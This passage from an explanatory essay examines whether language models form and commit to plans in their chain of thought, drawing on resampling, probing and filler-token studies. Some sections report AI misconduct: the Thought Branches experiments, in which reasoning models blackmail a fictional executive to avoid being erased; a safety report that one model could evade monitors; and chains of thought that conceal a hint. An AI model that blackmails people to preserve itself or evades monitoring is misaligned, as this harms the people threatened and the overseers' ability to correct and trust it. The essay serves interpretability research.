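| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
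|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed the text more on tasks it found harder. The planted errors also differed, since those in GSM8K were numerical and those in the other tasks were verbal. To separate the two factors, Jia and Mu planted verbal errors in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors in the harder arithmetic problems, which did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty for the model therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

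Reasoning models recover from most such changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open models at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. One alteration replaced a step with the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic, such as bias in machine learning data. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the right answer. Early changes did more damage than late ones. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" helped the models recover, though noise in the text could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

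A model that returns to the problem after such an interruption could have made a new plan by attending again to the question and the earlier reasoning, which were still in the text. Its return therefore doesn't show that it held the original plan internally throughout. The researchers also checked only the final answer, which a model can reach by a different method, and used only problems that all nine models had solved.

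Removing steps often makes little difference either. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 98% of problems right whether or not its reasoning skipped steps, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 89%. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) concludes that only a small subset of steps influences the answer, mixed in with "decorative" ones. Averaging over all steps could therefore hide a large effect of planning sentences.

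### A hundred versions of one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence separately. They chose ten mathematics problems that a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, with an average of 144 sentences. They then proceeded as follows:

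1. Keep the text up to a sentence *S*, include *S*, and let the model finish the solution 100 times.
2. Keep the same text without *S*, and let the model write a new sentence and finish the solution 100 times.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from *S*, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Compare the final answers.

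If *p*(*a*) is the share of runs with *S* that end in answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the share among the runs with a different sentence, the importance of *S* is

Σ *q*(*a*) log(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)), summed over all answers *a*.

The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In an invented example, the model gets the right answer in 80% of runs with *S* and 40% without it, and every other run gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms.

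Another language model sorted the sentences into eight categories. When Bogdan and colleagues let the reasoning model finish, sentences that state a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack had higher importance than those that recall facts or calculate. When they instead made it answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect, because they change what the model can answer at that point. A plan may already have made those calculations likely without yet changing the answer.

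One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until the thirteenth sentence, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first. From that sentence on, far more of the runs ended in the right answer. Forced answering did not detect this shift because the model had not yet done the conversion.

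This design tests the three readings well because both sets of runs share all the text before the sentence, and therefore all the hidden states at those positions. The runs differ only in what the model samples from there on. If the earlier states had already fixed the plan, changing the sentence should have left the answers much the same. High importance therefore counts against the views that planning sentences are idle phrases or that they only report a settled plan.

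The model could still form an internal plan partway through the sentence. It might sample "Alternatively", represent a new method as a result, and then describe it. Researchers would have to resample from the middle of sentences to test this. The problems were also ones the model solved only some of the time, so something in the text or the sampling had to affect whether it succeeded.

A change in the answer doesn't show that the model followed its plan, but Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much one sentence raises the chance that another appears later. If the model checks the case *n* = 1 in 90% of runs after "I will try induction first" and in 20% of runs after other sentences, the effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. These numbers are also invented.

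The researchers found signs that later tokens draw directly on planning sentences. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, most often plans, doubts and checks. When the researchers blocked all attention to a sentence, the effects on later sentences correlated with the resampling results, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together. These correlations are modest, and a sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives.

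### Plans that return after deletion

A model may write a deleted plan again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to erase it and is having an affair. They took chains of thought that ended in blackmail from four reasoning models and resampled them sentence by sentence. They called a sentence resilient if they had to resample many times before its content stopped reappearing.

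Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed Kyle. Important planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten him by email, were harder to remove, and removing them changed the blackmail rate more.

This pattern suggests that a written plan is partly a report and partly an instruction. A plan that keeps returning after its sentence is deleted has another source, which could be the emails in the prompt rather than a plan in the hidden states. The large effect of removing the sentence suggests that writing the plan down also matters. But Macar and colleagues measured this effect only in runs where nothing similar appeared later. A run that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason, so some of the difference comes from how they selected the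 runs.

Their other experiments show that the results of the swap test depend on where the new sentence comes from. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In mathematics, the immediate effects were reversed, with the model ignoring 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. If a model ignores a handwritten "I will try contradiction first", it may still be following an earlier plan, or the sentence may not fit the surrounding text. A better replacement would be a plan to use contradiction that the model itself generated when resampled from the same point.

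### Text that helps without its apparent meaning

If writing helps a model, the help may not come from what the words mean to a reader. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a log from A*, a standard search algorithm, before the route. The log listed the squares A* had considered and their costs. The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and routes, but took each log from a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid route in new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

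| Log in the training examples | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct log | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Log from another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models in the last row wrote no logs that were valid for the maze they were given. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes made valid routes less likely to come with valid logs. For the model trained on correct logs of cave-like mazes, it raised the share of valid routes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

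This is good evidence that intermediate text can help a model even if its apparent content is irrelevant. It is less informative about plans such as "I will try induction first". A search log isn't a plan, and a log from the wrong maze contains nothing useful about the right one, so training wouldn't have taught the network to use its content. By contrast, human writing used to train a model includes many proofs in which the word "induction" does predict the next steps. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they trained an existing Qwen3 model further on the mazes, but they didn't test plans in ordinary English.

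The reasoning text may help by giving the network extra forward passes for calculation unrelated to the text's content, as the padding zeros in Wu and colleagues' multiplication test seem to have done. Researchers test this with filler, such as rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models trained on a mixture of filler and real reasoning gained nothing from filler on the longer problems. One model did well on shorter problems, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots.

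Newer models do benefit somewhat from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a letter-position task, and Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6% on one that requires adding two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

Deleting a sentence such as "I will try induction first" also removes several forward passes, so a model might do worse without the sentence even if it was only a copied phrase. Replacing it with filler of the same length would be a fairer test than deleting it.

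### Whether stated plans match what follows

The simplest check on a written plan is whether the model carries it out. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on speech models, describes a test on 300 dialogue examples that pair a written plan with a response. An automatic judge found that the response fully carried out the plan in 91.3% of cases, compared with 6.0% when the researchers paired plans with random responses. The plans were therefore specific, but they may not have shaped the responses, because a plan and a response can match just because both suit the same request.

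Plans in the prompt affect what software agents do. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix software problems, using four language models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan improved the results, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, which suggests that the models did not ignore it. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training. Because people supplied the plans, the study shows that models can follow written plans but not where a model's own plans come from.

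A mismatch between plan and actions is also hard to interpret. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures the share of still-needed steps that an agent completes within a limited number of interactions. An agent may score badly because it reached that limit, even if the plan guided everything it did.

Comparing written plans with internal states is harder, and the text may leave out what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. Written reasoning is therefore still useful evidence, but not enough by itself.

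Reasoning text can also steer a model towards an answer without containing an explicit plan. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured option B, and selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the influence was spread across the text rather than confined to one sentence.

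## Several possible futures and commitment to one

Suppose again that a model has written "I will try" at the start of its proof about odd numbers, and that the next word has a 60% chance of being "induction" and a 40% chance of being "contradiction". The sampling step picks one of them at random, so before that step there is no single future text for a hidden state to represent.

In practice, the random numbers come from a formula. An engineer who knew its starting value could work out the next token in advance, but the network can't, because it receives only the chosen token, not the random numbers. This difficulty disappears if the software always picks the most probable token, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments, because the prompt then has exactly one continuation. However, reasoning models usually choose tokens by random sampling.

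### What a state could represent before the draw

The simplest proposal is that a future-directed state represents the most likely continuation, here a proof by induction. If its content is descriptive, the state is wrong in 40% of runs. That is tolerable, since a forecaster who announces rain whenever the chance is 60% is wrong just as often. A worse problem is that the most likely continuation depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the model has two ways of writing the induction proof, at 30% each, and only one way of writing the proof by contradiction, at 40%, then the most likely method is induction but the most likely proof is by contradiction. Hardly any exact text is likely. If the top choice had a probability of 90% at each of 100 tokens, the whole text would have a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

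Alternatively, the state could represent both methods and their odds. The final-layer state at "try" does this almost by definition, because the model turns it into the two probabilities. The proposal is more interesting for earlier states, such as the one at the end of the prompt. Showing that such a state has the odds wrong takes many runs rather than one. If the state represents 60/40 odds and the model uses induction in 90 of 100 runs, the state misrepresents what the model will do.

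The odds also depend on the temperature, a number set outside the network that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With *T* = 0.5, 60/40 becomes 69/31, and with *T* close to zero the model almost always chooses induction. The hidden state at "try" is the same at every temperature, so it can't represent the true odds at all of them. It may represent the odds at a temperature of 1, the setting used in pretraining, or only how strongly the text so far supports each word.

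On a third proposal, the state represents a goal that many continuations would meet, such as a valid proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Either word is compatible with this goal, and only a failed proof would leave it unmet. This proposal suits directive content and fits Ward's requirement that a state be able to reach its outcome through different behaviours. But the goal doesn't explain why the model favours induction, or why it would stick with induction after choosing it. The prompt also states the goal, so a probe could pick it up from there.

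A network could contain states that represent the goal, the most likely method, and the probabilities of the different methods. To tell these states apart, researchers could keep the theorem fixed and reword the prompt so that the probability of a proof by induction changes from 60% to 95%, and then to 30%. A state for the goal should stay the same. A state for the most likely method should change only when induction is no longer the most likely, and a state for the probabilities should change each time.

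### Information about routes not taken

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states carry information about correct answers that a model could have given but didn't. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-3 model on an invented grammar and on a path-finding task. They then trained helper networks, without giving them any information about the task, to compress hidden states into codes and reconstruct the states from those codes. They used these networks instead of probes because a probe may learn the task itself.

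In the easier version of the path-finding task, the hidden states for one prompt contain about 590,000 numbers on average, and the helper network replaced them all with one of 256 codes. Another helper network gave each later final-layer state one of 64 codes. The researchers then counted how often each code *a* for the prompt occurred together with each code *b* for the later state, and calculated the mutual information

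I(*A*;*B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. It would be one bit if each side had only two codes, equally common and always paired in the same way. The values depend on the number of codes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within the same experiment.

In the grammar task, a model read the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and completed it. The model's encoding of the prompt carried more information about the first new token than about any later one. It carried only about a fifth as much information about the token ten positions after that. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline.

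In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model writes a route from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 9 5 2". The prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate point (5 in this example) than about the first (9). On routes with four intermediate points, information about the later points also stayed fairly high. The researchers suggest that the models work backwards from the goal, which is also how a model has to solve the star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*. They conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task.

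Another possible explanation is that later states also attend to the prompt, so they would share information with the prompt's states even if those states anticipated nothing. This could also explain the difference between the tasks, because every point on a route has to come from the list in the prompt, while a word in the grammar depends mostly on the words just before it.

To study the routes a model does not take, the researchers built each graph with two correct routes from point 1 to point 2 and at least one decoy, which starts at point 1 but never reaches point 2. The routes shared no intermediate points. For prompts that a model solved, the researchers divided the information its states carried about the unused correct route by the information they carried about a decoy. Some models were trained to predict only the next token, and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

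| Training | Ratio, short routes | Correct, short routes | Ratio, long routes | Correct, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states distinguish an unused correct route from a dead end. The ratios for long routes may be lower partly because the researchers measured them differently. They used one code for each whole short route, but for long routes they averaged the information about separate points.

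These results are evidence that the states carry information about more than the most likely continuation, but weaker evidence that they represent a range of possible future texts. To choose a route, the model has to identify which ones reach point 2, and two do. A state that marks both as connected to the goal could just describe the graph in the prompt. The study also didn't intervene on the states, so it can't show whether the information about the unused route affects what the model writes.

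### Words at which the outcome forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how the range of possible outcomes changes as a model writes. They started from one answer by GPT-3.5. At each token, they substituted every alternative that was reasonably probable, let the model finish many times, and recorded the final answers. If *o*(*w*) is the distribution of final answers after token *w*, then the distribution at that position is

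*o* = Σ *p*(*w*) *o*(*w*), summed over the possible tokens *w*.

In the proof example, the chance of an induction proof might be 60% before a token is drawn and nearly 100% or 0% after it. Bigelow and colleagues call a token with such a large effect a forking token. For one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, when the distribution suddenly collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

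Some forks occurred at unexpected places, such as punctuation marks. The paper suggests that models may therefore not plan their final answers, but in effect choose the outcome as they sample each token. However, planning can also make a small word a fork. After "Someone who handles financial records is", sampling "a" rules out "accountant". In the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested, internal states representing the noun had already influenced the choice of article. A fork at an article therefore shows that the outcome was still open, but the model may already have represented several possible outcomes.

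Small samples can also create apparent forks. If the true split is 60/40, an estimate from 20 continuations will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 200 continuations for each likely alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, and the distributions stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at only a few points. The study did not test larger models or open-ended answers.

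Resampling shows when an outcome is settled, which can happen before the model represents it. In the Tele-Lens study, the trained model followed the counting procedure for Parity so reliably that nearly all runs on a string such as 72717 would end in "odd", even if resampled from the first token. Yet the probe found no sign of that answer until the counting was over.

Amir Zur and colleagues examined hidden states more directly in *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?* (2025). They report that hidden states during a chain of thought predict the distribution of final answers that resampling produces, as we should expect if the states represent several possible answers. As with other probes, this result needs to be compared with predictions made from the text alone, since the text may also show that a question is still open. Zur and colleagues also found that steering changed a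 model's answer most easily where the outcome was still uncertain, which they interpret as a sign that the model had not yet committed to an answer.

### What commitment requires

For Michael Bratman, commitment includes settling on an action, not reconsidering it without a good reason, and making other plans that fit with it. Someone can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but intending to eat the cake settles the matter. Similarly, intending to go on holiday rules out accepting other invitations for that week. Bratman argues that because people have limited time to deliberate, it helps them to treat some questions as closed.

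Iwan Williams has doubts about commitment beyond the rival rhymes that were active together in Claude. He told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that a language model's states bias it towards an outcome without settling which one occurs, and that repeated runs can end in different words. He said the problem may lie in the architecture, since these networks always have many features active at once, and a bias towards the right output is usually good enough for the task. He leaves open that researchers may find a state that does settle on one option.

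Variation between runs is weak evidence against commitment. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two holidays can be fully committed once they book one, even though the toss could have gone the other way. In the proof example, the relevant evidence is how the model proceeds after the draw. The rhyme features are also weak evidence, because they were active before the model had written any of the second line, and people also weigh several options before they decide. There would be stronger evidence against commitment if "habit" still had a large influence after the model had written "His hunger was like a starving".

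The argument from architecture also proves too little, because many active features can still produce a nearly certain choice, as they did when GPT-OSS-20B chose its moves in the grid after reasoning. Such a choice meets Bratman's requirement that an intention settle between options, but only for the next move.

Williams has a stronger case if the doubt is about persistence. Once "contradiction" is in the text, the model can keep to its method without any internal state that holds the choice fixed. A model that works out its current task again at every step, like the one Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, may look committed because it keeps reaching the same conclusion, but it could reach a different one if the context changed.

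### Changing course

Reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else. They can do this and still have been committed to the first approach, because Bratman's account allows people to reconsider when they have good reason to. A mathematician who gives up on induction because the algebra doesn't work was still committed to it. Backtracking counts against commitment only if the model changes methods without meeting an obstacle.

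The evidence doesn't settle whether models consider several possible futures and commit to one. Boppana and colleagues found a link between backtracking and shifts in their probe's prediction. This suggests that "wait" is more than a habit of style, but a model that never had a plan can also change its best guess. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, the models that recovered from interruptions had kept to the goal, but not necessarily to a method.

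Suppose a model proving the theorem by induction checks the case *n* = 1 and then abandons the method. The table compares what researchers should find if the model was revising a plan with what they should find if it never had one.

| | Revising a plan | Never had a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | A state represents the step from *n* to *n* + 1, which the model hasn't written yet, and steers the text towards it | No state represents that step, and each line follows from the text so far |
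| After a harmless interruption | The model returns to induction | The model uses whichever method the new text makes likely |
| After an obstacle | The state for the step weakens, and the model changes method | The model may change method, because proofs that get stuck often continue that way |
| After the change | The model drops work that served only induction and keeps what is still useful | Leftover steps from the induction proof may reappear |

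Researchers can't tell from the text alone which of these explanations is right, because a model could learn from human proofs both to return to a method after an interruption and to give it up after a dead end. They would have to find the internal state that represents the unwritten step and suppress it before the model reaches the obstacle. If the model then drifts away from induction, the state was keeping it on the plan. If the model carries on as before and writes "wait" at the same point, the state wasn't doing this, and the model probably changed method in response to the text.
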